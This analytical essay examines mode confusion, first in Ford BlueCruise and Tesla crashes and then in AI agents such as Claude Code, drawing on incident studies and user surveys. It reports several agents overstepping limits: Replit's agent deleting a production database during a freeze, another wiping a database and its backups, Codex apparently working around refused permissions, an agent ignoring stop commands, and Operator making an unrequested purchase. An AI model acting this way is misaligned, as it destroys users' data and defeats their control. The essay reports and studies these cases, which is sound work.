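Ford had tested drivers' understanding years before the crashes. *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* (The Wall Street Journal, February 2026) described confidential Ford documents from 2018 and 2019, which the company had given to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

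In 2018, Ford had more than 40 people drive a Cadillac with General Motors' Super Cruise on a highway in Michigan. If the automatic steering failed and the car left its lane, the driver was supposed to steer it back. One driver in four wrongly thought the system would do this. Four in five missed the first warning to take the wheel, a flashing green light, but noticed later ones.

In 2019, Ford used a Californian highway to test the system it was developing. More than half the drivers failed to press the correct cruise control button, and 60% believed the car would return to its lane by itself. When Ford simulated an event that required drivers to take over, 10% did not respond to the first prompts.

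The belief about returning to the lane is mode confusion even if the driver knows which mode is on. If the steering rarely fails, ordinary use will do little to correct that belief.

Ford told the newspaper it had improved the dashboard graphics and the wording of alerts before releasing BlueCruise. It said nearly all participants in pre-launch tests understood the critical parts of the system after a single drive. It also said it had since seen no signs of confusion in customer feedback or its own research. General Motors said the 2018 results did not reflect its current system or how familiar drivers have become with the technology.

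The high score after one drive is encouraging, but its significance depends on what Ford counted as critical. Drivers could have learned which button to press without learning about the 65 mph threshold. Beggiato's studies also found that drivers gradually forget limitations they don't encounter, so a first-day test is poor evidence of what owners believe a year later. Customer feedback is even weaker evidence, because owners can't report a misunderstanding they don't know they have.

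Ford also argued that its technology is safer than unassisted driving if the driver pays attention. The NTSB cites an insurance industry study of Nissan and BMW cars in which partial automation did not lower crash rates beyond what collision warnings and emergency braking already achieved. The study doesn't refute Ford's claim, because it covered other makers' cars, some of them from 2013, but the claim depends heavily on the driver paying attention.

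### The San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes

On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of a motorway in San Antonio, Texas. The Honda's driver died. The Ford was going about 75 mph, and the Honda was in clear view for about 12 seconds before the crash. The Ford's driver, who was following directions to a charging station, looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. The car alerted him twice during that time.

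Eight days later, another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary car in Philadelphia and pushed it into a second one, killing two people. The Mach-E was going 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. The NTSB estimated the driver's blood alcohol level at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the legal limit. She had probably been looking at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel.

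Neither driver braked or swerved, and neither car did so automatically. Both cars were traveling above 65 mph, so adaptive cruise control would not have slowed them for a stationary vehicle. Emergency braking is a separate system and was switched on in both cars, but Ford told investigators that the company would not expect current systems to react to a stationary vehicle at such speeds at night.

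The board named the drivers' failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes. It attributed this to distraction caused by overreliance on the automation, and in Philadelphia also to alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis. The board did not mention mode confusion in either statement of probable cause. Ford said the investigation found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise, as Skores reported in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*. That may well be true, in which case an analysis listing only broken parts would have missed both crashes.

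### Was either driver confused about the mode?

The San Antonio driver seems to have known which mode he was in. Earlier in the journey, BlueCruise twice changed from hands-free to hands-required and displayed an alert to hold the wheel, and both times he took hold of it within two seconds. After the crash he told police that BlueCruise had been on. In Philadelphia, the system changed state four times in 21 seconds, ending in hands-free mode less than 90 seconds before impact. The NTSB could not interview that driver, so there is little evidence of what she thought the car was doing.

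It is harder to tell whether the San Antonio driver knew what hands-free mode would do about a stopped car. The NTSB judged that he was familiar with BlueCruise. He had bought the car new, driven it more than 11,000 miles and shown knowledge of the system when he spoke to Ford. But Mauro and colleagues found with airline pilots that experience is poor evidence of understanding, and the manual did not mention the limit that mattered most. He could have known a lot about BlueCruise and still expected it to brake for a stopped car. He declined the NTSB's requests for an interview, so this is only a possibility.

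Calling a driver's behavior "overreliance" does not establish whether he misunderstood the car. The board defines the term as using automation without properly monitoring it, or in situations for which it is not designed. That covers both a driver who knows the car may not brake and looks away anyway, and one who looks away because he believes it will. An alarm that makes drivers look up might help both, but only the second also needs to learn that the car may not brake.

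At the NTSB's hearing, according to the Associated Press, vice chair Michael Graham said that manufacturers explain the difficulty of detecting stationary objects only in manuals that many owners don't read in full. Ford's manual, however, did not specifically address stationary vehicles, though it listed other conditions that could degrade emergency braking, such as vehicles without tail lights at night.

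The cars' software also misclassified drivers. Ford's camera-based monitoring system treated drivers as distracted after they had looked away for five continuous seconds, but a glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds restarted the count. In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the road for a total of one second over three glances, and the system classified him as attentive. It also classified the driver in Philadelphia as attentive, because it could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. In STPA terms, the system had a wrong process model of the driver. An analyst who lists only the driver's beliefs about the car would miss this error.

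The board asked Ford to make the monitoring system detect repeated short distractions and phones in the driver's line of sight. These changes address inattention but would not by themselves correct a driver's false belief about the brakes. Ford has updated BlueCruise since the first version, but the NTSB's chair said the crashes would still have happened with the newer version, Shepardson reported for Reuters.

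### What happens when the driver presses the accelerator

Cars with adaptive cruise control generally let the driver override it by pressing the accelerator. This is useful when the system is too cautious, such as when the driver wants to overtake. While the driver presses the pedal, cruise control can't slow the car, but the car may keep steering itself. The driver may not realize which part of the task they have taken back. On the Mach-E, pressing the accelerator can also override emergency braking.

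Degani's cruise control surprised him when he took his foot off the pedal. Here the danger comes while the foot is still on it.

The best-known case is *Benavides v. Tesla*, which a federal jury in Miami decided in August 2025. In 2019 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove through the end of a road in Key Largo, Florida, and struck a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. The driver, George McGee, had his foot on the accelerator while he reached for his dropped phone. Tesla argued that pressing the accelerator overrode Autopilot and that McGee was to blame. McGee accepted blame for his part, but testified that he had trusted the technology too much and had expected the car to warn him and brake if something was in front of it. The jury held Tesla one-third responsible.

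If McGee held that expectation while his foot was on the pedal, he was wrong about what the car would do in its actual state, which is mode confusion. He was also plainly distracted. His testimony is better evidence of what a driver believed than the BlueCruise investigators had, but he gave it years after the crash, when he knew what the car had failed to do. It also does not show whether he had never learned that the accelerator suspends the braking, or had learned it but did not think of it while searching for his phone.

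An override alone is even less informative. Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, reported in July that investigators had found that the driver had overridden the system in another crash, which NHTSA was also examining. A driver may override a system because he misunderstands it, understands it and disagrees with it, or lets his foot slip. The finding does not show which happened.

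After a crash in Ohio in May 2025, the driver's account conflicted with the recorded data. He was driving a Ford F-150 with his wife, a Ford engineer, when it accelerated on an exit ramp and rolled over. According to The Wall Street Journal, he said he had tapped the brakes, and his wife told Ford he had tried to switch BlueCruise off but could not. Ford said the data showed that he had turned cruise control off and pressed the accelerator to the floor, and that neither BlueCruise nor cruise control had been active for the last 20 seconds. On Ford's account, the driver confused the pedals. He may also have confused the mode by believing that the automation was still on, but the data cannot show what he believed.

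### What the safety standards cover

ISO 26262, the main international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, covers hazards caused by malfunctions. Analysts rate each hazard by its severity, by how often drivers are in the relevant situation, and by *controllability*, roughly the ability of the people involved to avoid harm. A hazard is "simply controllable" if at least 99% of drivers could avoid harm, "normally controllable" if 90% to 99% could, and difficult to control if fewer could. A better controllability rating can lead to less demanding safety requirements.

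The rating therefore depends on an assumption about drivers, much as the 737 MAX assessment depended on one about pilots. In Ford's 2019 test, 10% of drivers did not respond to the first prompts to take over. If those drivers would have failed to avoid harm, the hazard would lie on the boundary between the two worse ratings. If most of them would have responded to later warnings in time, the hazard would get a better rating. An analyst needs to know what drivers will do and how long they will take, and a driver's wrong belief about who is steering affects both.

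No malfunction caused the BlueCruise crashes. ISO 21448 covers such cases, since it deals with hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its design or performance is inadequate, and with reasonably foreseeable misuse. Misuse includes a driver failing to steer back into the lane because they expect the car to do it. The standard gives analysts a reason to ask what drivers believe, but "misuse" is an awkward term for acting on a belief that nothing in the manual corrected.

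UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, sets approval rules for driver assistance in countries that apply it. Cars must monitor whether the driver is engaged and show the system's status, and manufacturers must provide information that does not mislead drivers about what the system can do. The US does not use this approval system, and the NTSB found that the country had no federal guidelines for how manufacturers should implement partial automation.

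A US rule on emergency braking may do more for a confused driver than any of these. Like keeping the MD-88's level-off armed, it would protect people whatever the driver believed. From September 2029, most new cars must be able to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, and must at least start braking at up to about 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph might hit the obstacle at about 39 mph if it began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. The lower speed would reduce the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%.

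Investigators also need better records. Manufacturers must report serious crashes involving partial automation to NHTSA, but they first have to find out about them. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum two weeks later, and of the Philadelphia crash from the NTSB after a month. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Ford reported 35 incidents, while Tesla, whose cars send much more crash data to the company, reported 2,439. The difference is probably due more to data collection than to safety.

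The NTSB wants new cars to record when partial automation was available, when it was engaged, what alerts the driver received, and when the system denied a request to activate. Denied requests could be especially useful for studying mode confusion. If a driver presses the button, the system does not engage, and the driver then takes both hands off the wheel, the record would be good evidence that the driver wrongly believed the automation was on, even if the driver could not be interviewed afterwards.

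## How much of this applies to AI assistants and agents?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal the user sets, such as tidying a folder, fixing a program or sending an email. Agents have a lot in common with driver assistance. People can start using either without training, both usually have several modes, and a software update can change how they behave.

### The modes of one agent

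Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, writes and runs software on the user's computer. Its permission modes determine which actions need the user's approval. The middle column below summarizes Anthropic's *permission modes* and related documentation. The right-hand column contains guesses based on the mode names, not findings about users.

| Mode | What happens when the agent tries to act | What a user might wrongly expect |
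|---|---|---|
| Manual | Every file change and shell command waits for approval | Every new session starts in this mode |
| Accept edits | File edits go ahead without approval, and so do some other file operations, including deletion | Deletions still need approval |
| Plan | The agent reads files and proposes a plan without editing the source files | Plan mode works the same way in every session |
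| Auto | Claude makes the permission decisions, and safeguards check actions before they run | A risky action will always bring up a request |
| Don't ask | The agent refuses anything the user has not approved in advance | The agent will go ahead without asking |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything goes ahead without approval | Nothing at all can bring up a request |

In Claude Code, "don't ask" has two meanings, which makes the interface ambiguous in the way Leveson described. When the agent requests permission for a command, the user can click "don't ask again", which approves similar commands in future. But in "don't ask" mode, the agent refuses any command that lacks such approval. Manual mode is also confusingly named "default" in settings files, according to Anthropic, although it is no longer the default on several subscription plans.

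Plan mode has a hidden state, so two Claude Code sessions can both show "plan mode on" and behave differently. Claude Code normally never approves changes to certain "protected paths" on the computer automatically. It can do so in plan mode, but only if the user started the session in a way that makes bypass mode available. Anthropic explains that the availability of auto mode also affects how plan mode handles some actions. Degani's cruise control had the same fault, since he could not tell from the switches whether the car would speed up again.

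Some modes are less obvious because they are not labeled. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT automatically chose between a fast model and a slower one that reasoned for longer, so consecutive questions could go to different models. A memory setting is also a mode, and users can be wrong about what it does. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes reports that ChatGPT addressed people by first names it had inferred from earlier conversations, even when they had switched memory off.

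### A mode change between sessions

Anthropic introduced auto mode on 24 March 2026 and released it to all users on 10 July, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic has since made it the default on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. For a user who had never chosen a starting mode, this change of default was an indirect mode transition. The example below follows one such user, who was accustomed to manual mode and missed the announcement.

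| Event | What the user sees | What has changed | What the user believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user starts a session before the change | "Manual mode on", then a request before each command | Nothing | Nothing runs without my approval |
| The user starts a session after the change | "Auto mode on" | Claude now makes the permission decisions | The same, but it is now false |
| The agent runs a command | No request | The command has taken effect | The agent has not yet tried to run anything |
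| The user presses Shift+Tab once, which used to switch from manual mode to accept edits | "Manual mode on" | Requests return | Edits will now go ahead without approval |

The last step is a mode error, though a fairly harmless one, because the user ends up with more control than intended. The third step is more dangerous because the user's main evidence of the change is that something has stopped appearing, which is the kind of signal Javaux advised designers never to use. The status bar does show the new mode throughout, so a user who looks at it and knows what "auto" means will not be confused.

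Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented but only 3% of individual permission requests, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Auto mode may well be safer than what many of these users were doing before, although these are the company's own figures, published to explain the new default.

The same data suggest that some users also hold a false belief about what they have approved in advance. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule pre-approving some shell commands. Many of these rules allowed any command that started Python, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent to allowing every command, since a Python program can do almost anything. A user who thinks such a rule is a narrow exception is wrong about what it permits, and no mode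 label would reveal the mistake.

### Failures in 695 incidents

Wang and colleagues looked for patterns in how people's interactions with agents go wrong. They began with 3,754 records in two public databases of AI incidents, found 950 candidates by searching for products, tags and titles, and kept 695 after checking the original reports. They sorted these into 12 types of failure, and one incident could belong to several. They also recorded whether the user was involved at each step (low autonomy, 453 incidents) or the agent took the lead (high autonomy, 242 incidents).

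The percentages below, calculated from their counts, cover the types that bear most closely on mode confusion.

| Type of failure | Share of low-autonomy incidents | Share of high-autonomy incidents |
|---|---|---|
| The agent goes beyond what the user understood they had delegated | 38% | 38% |
| Nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or other people | 25% | 16% |
| The user cannot tell what the agent is doing, has done or will do | 4% | 8% |
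| The user sees the problem but has no time to stop it | 1% | 22% |
| Permission given for one purpose extends to others | 4% | 12% |

The fourth row fits what happened in the cockpit. In one incident, a coding agent deleted a company's production database (the live data its business runs on) and the backups in about nine seconds, less time than the MD-88 captain had between turning the wheel and passing 5,000 feet. But Wang and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from differences between the counts, because the databases contain only failures that somebody made public. High-autonomy incidents also tend to be more recent, so the comparison is partly between older and newer products.

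The researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 records their search had passed over and found that 23 met their criteria. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents. The 23 fitted the existing types, which supports the categories, but the missed incidents make the counts less reliable.

Mode confusion is not one of the 12 types. The closest type, being unable to tell what the agent is doing, has 38 incidents in all. This is weak evidence that mode confusion is rare, because Wang and colleagues deliberately relied on what the reports described and did not infer anyone's mental state. They also note that neither database records how autonomously the agent was running or how many actions it took after the last human input. Like an equipment FMEA, such a record can describe the harm in detail but have nowhere to record what the user believed.

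### What users approve, and what they regret

In *Let the Agent Do It*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who used agents such as Claude Code, then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood what their agent was doing, while almost half the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. The two groups answered in different ways, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, 63% of those surveyed doubted whether agents did what they claimed to be doing, which is hard to reconcile with full understanding.

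Fewer than half of the volunteers (48%) said they read permission requests carefully. A third said they skimmed them, a fifth approved them by default, and a third had become less careful over time. However, 77% said they paid closer attention to requests to write, delete or gain greater privileges. These figures are self-reported, and the researchers found the volunteers largely through professional contacts and social media.

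One interviewee was using OpenAI's Codex in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission, and refused several requests. The agent then stopped asking but kept working. It may have found a method that needed no permission, as agents often do, and the interviewee could not tell whether that method stayed within the limits. The interviewee apparently meant to rule out a whole approach, but the system recorded only the refusal of particular actions. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users say whether a refusal applies to a particular action or to the whole approach.

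In *Assistant or Actor*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) watched twenty computer science undergraduates use an agent for the first time. The students gave OpenClaw, an open-source agent, five tasks in a fixed order: finding a payment deadline, writing and sending an email to a professor, comparing internships, planning a schedule, and checking an assignment before submission. They rated each task on scales from 1 to 5.

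The students trusted the agent least on the email task, where their average trust was 3.10, compared with 3.80 to 3.95 on the others. This was also the task where they most wanted it to ask before acting, with an average of 4.65, compared with 2.40 to 2.85. All 20 objected that it had sent the email without a preview or confirmation, even though the task was to send one and most thought the email itself was adequate. One student acknowledged telling the agent to send it but still thought it should have paused first.

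Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret" and distinguish it from automation surprise, which they describe as confusion about what a system did or why. The students understood that the agent had sent an email but wished it had asked first. The two overlap under the broader definition of automation surprise, which is an event the user did not expect. A student who assumed the agent would show a draft first was wrong about whether it was in a mode where it asks before acting or one where it proceeds without asking. Eight students were also surprised that it had saved the schedule as a file.

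The study cannot show how many students held such a false belief, because nobody asked them before each task what they expected the agent to do. The closest measure was a rating of how well they had understood what it would do, given afterwards. The rating was lowest for the email, at 3.20, but the differences between tasks were not statistically significant. The fixed order and small sample are further reasons for caution. Another agent might also have shown a draft.

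### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's production database during a freeze on changes. The founder had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything, according to Wang and colleagues, who drew on incident databases and press reports. The agent later wrote, "I deleted the entire database without permission during an active code and action freeze".

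On this account, the agent breached a stated restriction. Whether the founder was confused about the mode depends on what the founder thought the freeze did. If the founder believed that the freeze had locked the database, this was mode confusion, because the agent could still delete data. If the founder knew that the freeze was only an instruction and expected the agent to obey it, the founder was right about the mode but wrong about how reliably the agent followed instructions. The published account does not establish which of these the founder believed. The agent's apparent confession does not help, because it describes only the breach. It also may not explain accurately why the agent acted, since a language model can produce such a message whether or not it is true.

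The distinction matters when choosing a remedy. An indicator showing "instruction only, database not locked" would help a founder who believed in a lock, but not one who already knew there was none. In either case, training the model to follow instructions more reliably would make a breach less likely, and an actual lock would prevent it.

In the nine-second deletion, the agent used an access token that the company had obtained for managing internet domains, but the token also allowed it to delete the production database. Anyone who thought the token was limited to domains was mistaken about what the agent could do, and would have been mistaken even if the agent had followed every instruction.

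### Where the comparison with cockpits holds

Both AI agents and cockpit automation can be in a state the user cannot see. A user in plan mode may not know whether bypass mode is available, just as the MD-88 captain did not know that his level-off had disarmed. Feedback can be equally weak. In one incident described by Wang and colleagues, a user asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to organize a desktop and could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs was gone.

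Users of agents also tend to be involved only occasionally, like pilots supervising an autopilot. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 40% of respondents sometimes let an agent run with little active monitoring. By the time such a user looks, the agent may have taken dozens of actions. Taking back control can also be difficult. A director of AI alignment at Meta sent stop commands from her phone to an OpenClaw agent that was deleting her email, but they did not halt it. It had deleted more than 200 messages before she reached her computer and ended the program.

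The comparison is weaker for behaviour within a mode. The MD-88's autopilot always did the same thing in the same circumstances, so a pilot could in principle learn its rules. In auto mode, an AI model decides whether an action should go ahead, and it may treat two similar commands differently because of what came earlier in the conversation. A user could know which mode is on and everything in the manual about it, and still be unable to predict the next decision.

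Users also give agents instructions in ordinary language. When a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, it bought a dozen for about $31, though he apparently expected it only to report prices. Reporting and buying work like different modes, but no switch or label marked the difference. An instruction such as "Don't touch the database" likewise creates a restriction that no display shows, and the user may not know whether it still applies an hour later or in a new conversation.

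The last difference is training. Wang and colleagues point out that research on supervising automation mostly concerned trained operators of machines with fixed functions. The lack of comparable training probably makes mode confusion more likely among users of agents, though pilots' results on Mauro and colleagues' questionnaire are a reason not to expect too much from training.

### Mode tables and state-machine checks

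These differences limit what an analyst can write down. Suppose an agent has six permission modes, a memory that can be on or off, and three models. A table of its modes needs

$$6 \times 2 \times 3 = 36$$

rows, which is manageable. If the user has also given five instructions during the conversation, and the agent may or may not still be following each of them, the number becomes

$$36 \times 2^5 = 1{,}152$$

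A model checker could cope with that many, but the analyst cannot know in advance what the five instructions will be.

Checking is still useful for the parts that are ordinary software. In accept-edits mode, a user might reasonably believe that edits go ahead but deletions wait for approval. A search comparing this belief with Anthropic's documentation would find a mismatch after two events, when the user selects accept edits and the agent then deletes a file. An analyst could find the two meanings of "don't ask" in the same way. Neither search requires knowing how the AI model works, because fixed rules determine both outcomes.

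The method is less useful for auto mode. An analyst can say only that the safeguards may or may not stop a destructive command. A user who believes exactly this passes Bredereke and Lankenau's test but cannot use the belief to plan. A user who believes that the safeguards always stop such commands fails the test, and improving the safeguards will not change that unless they become perfect.

The analyst therefore needs a measured rate as well as a diagram. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent attempts a destructive command on one task in 50 and the safeguards miss one such command in 100. One task in 5,000 then ends in damage. A user who gives the agent ten tasks every working day would see this about once in two years, and a company with 100 such users would see it about once a week. As with the 737's rare mode changes, the company is much better able to discover the problem than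 any one user.

### When an update makes experience misleading

Such a rate holds only for the version on which somebody measured it. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Gagan Bansal and colleagues studied what happens when an AI system that advises people gets an update. They argued that an update can make the system more accurate and its users less so, if it makes new errors in cases where people have learned to trust it. They measured an update's compatibility with users' experience roughly as

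$$\text{compatibility} = \frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version got right}}$$

For example, suppose the old version is right in 80 of 100 cases, and the user has learned to recognize the other 20 and handles them correctly without it, so together they get all 100 right. The new version is right in 90 cases, but its ten errors all fall among the 80 that the user no longer checks. The user accepts those errors and still handles the same 20 cases alone, so together they get only 90 right. The new version is right in 70 of the 80 cases the old version got right, so its compatibility score is 70/80, or 0.875. Bansal and colleagues found that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates on three real prediction tasks, and proposed penalizing new errors during training.

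Their work concerned systems that give one answer at a time, which someone can mark right or wrong. An update to an agent can also change whether it asks before acting, how far it goes beyond a request, or what a key does. The change to auto mode altered two of these. An agent's maker could measure compatibility by running the old and new versions on the same tasks and counting the cases in which only the new one acted without asking.

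Recent research gives some reason to expect that users will be slow to adjust when an agent is updated. Pochampally and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, in which people based their expectations of a multi-purpose AI system on their earlier experiences with it and revised them cautiously from one task to the next. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 32% said they supervised an agent less closely once it had performed reliably, which is sensible while the agent stays the same. But neither Salerno's study nor Pochampally's followed users through an update, so the evidence that updates to agents cause mode confusion is still indirect.

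### STPA for AI products

In *From Silos to Systems* (2024), Rismani, Dobbe and Moon adapted STPA to AI in a guideline called PHASE. They developed it by analysing three systems: one that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, one that adjusts insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards.

The PHASE guideline keeps the four steps of STPA but changes what analysts consider in them. Losses can include loss of privacy or creativity as well as injury. A component can be a controller in one situation and a controlled process in another. This fits Claude Code well, since the user makes the permission decisions in manual mode and Claude makes them in auto mode. PHASE also adds loss scenarios in which existing safeguards don't keep up with retraining, an update or a new use, which gives analysts a reason to ask what users learned from the previous version.

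PHASE does have a place for users' beliefs. Rismani and colleagues treat a user's wrong mental model as a mismatch between the controller's process model and the system's actual behaviour, and consider it typical of AI products used by non-experts. Their example is a doctor who does not understand the reason for a sepsis alarm and orders the wrong test. This identifies a gap in the doctor's knowledge but not what the doctor believes instead, so it gives a designer little to work with. An entry for an agent could be more specific, as in this illustration:

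| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Unsafe control action | User selects accept-edits mode while the agent is working on files that have no backup |
| Hazard | The agent can permanently delete files the user needs |
| User's process model | Edits will go ahead, but the agent will ask before deleting anything |
| Feedback | The status bar shows "accept edits on" |
| Why the action seems right | Deleting a file is not usually called editing it |
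| Requirement | The user must be able to recover any file the agent deletes without asking |
| Event that triggers a review | A new model, or any change to what the mode allows |

None of the three systems was an agent. Rismani carried out the analyses herself, and her co-authors reviewed them. The guideline may work well for agents, but these cases don't show how many mode confusions other analysts would find with it.

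### A design rule for modes

Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, offer designers a simpler tool, a set of 14 rules drawn from 120 articles. They revised the rules after trials with two groups of practitioners, of eight and then thirteen people. One rule is that a display should show the current mode, how the system works in that mode, what its goals are, and what will make it switch to another.

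Judged from its documentation, Claude Code's status bar meets the first requirement, because it always shows the current mode. It is less clear about how the system works, since the label "accept edits on" leaves out deletion and users could read "don't ask on" as the opposite of what it does. The goals are clear enough for planning but vague for auto mode, because users can't tell from the name what the safeguards try to prevent. They also can't tell from the mode name what the next press of Shift+Tab will select, or that an update could change the starting mode.

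A longer label, such as "edits and deletions allowed without asking", would be an easy fix for one of these problems. But Jalaeian and colleagues acknowledge that their rules still need testing in practice, and the eye-tracking study of Boeing 747 pilots suggests that many users would not look at the label.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act makes some of this work compulsory for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education and medical devices. A general-purpose coding agent is not normally high-risk, but an agent that screens job applicants probably would be. Article 9 requires providers to manage risks throughout a system's life, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse, and to take account of the knowledge and training they can expect of its users. Article 14 requires them to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand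 its limits, interpret its output, resist relying on it too much, and override or stop it.

Neither article mentions modes or requires a record of what users believe, though a provider would struggle to show that overseers understand a system without testing what they expect it to do. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.
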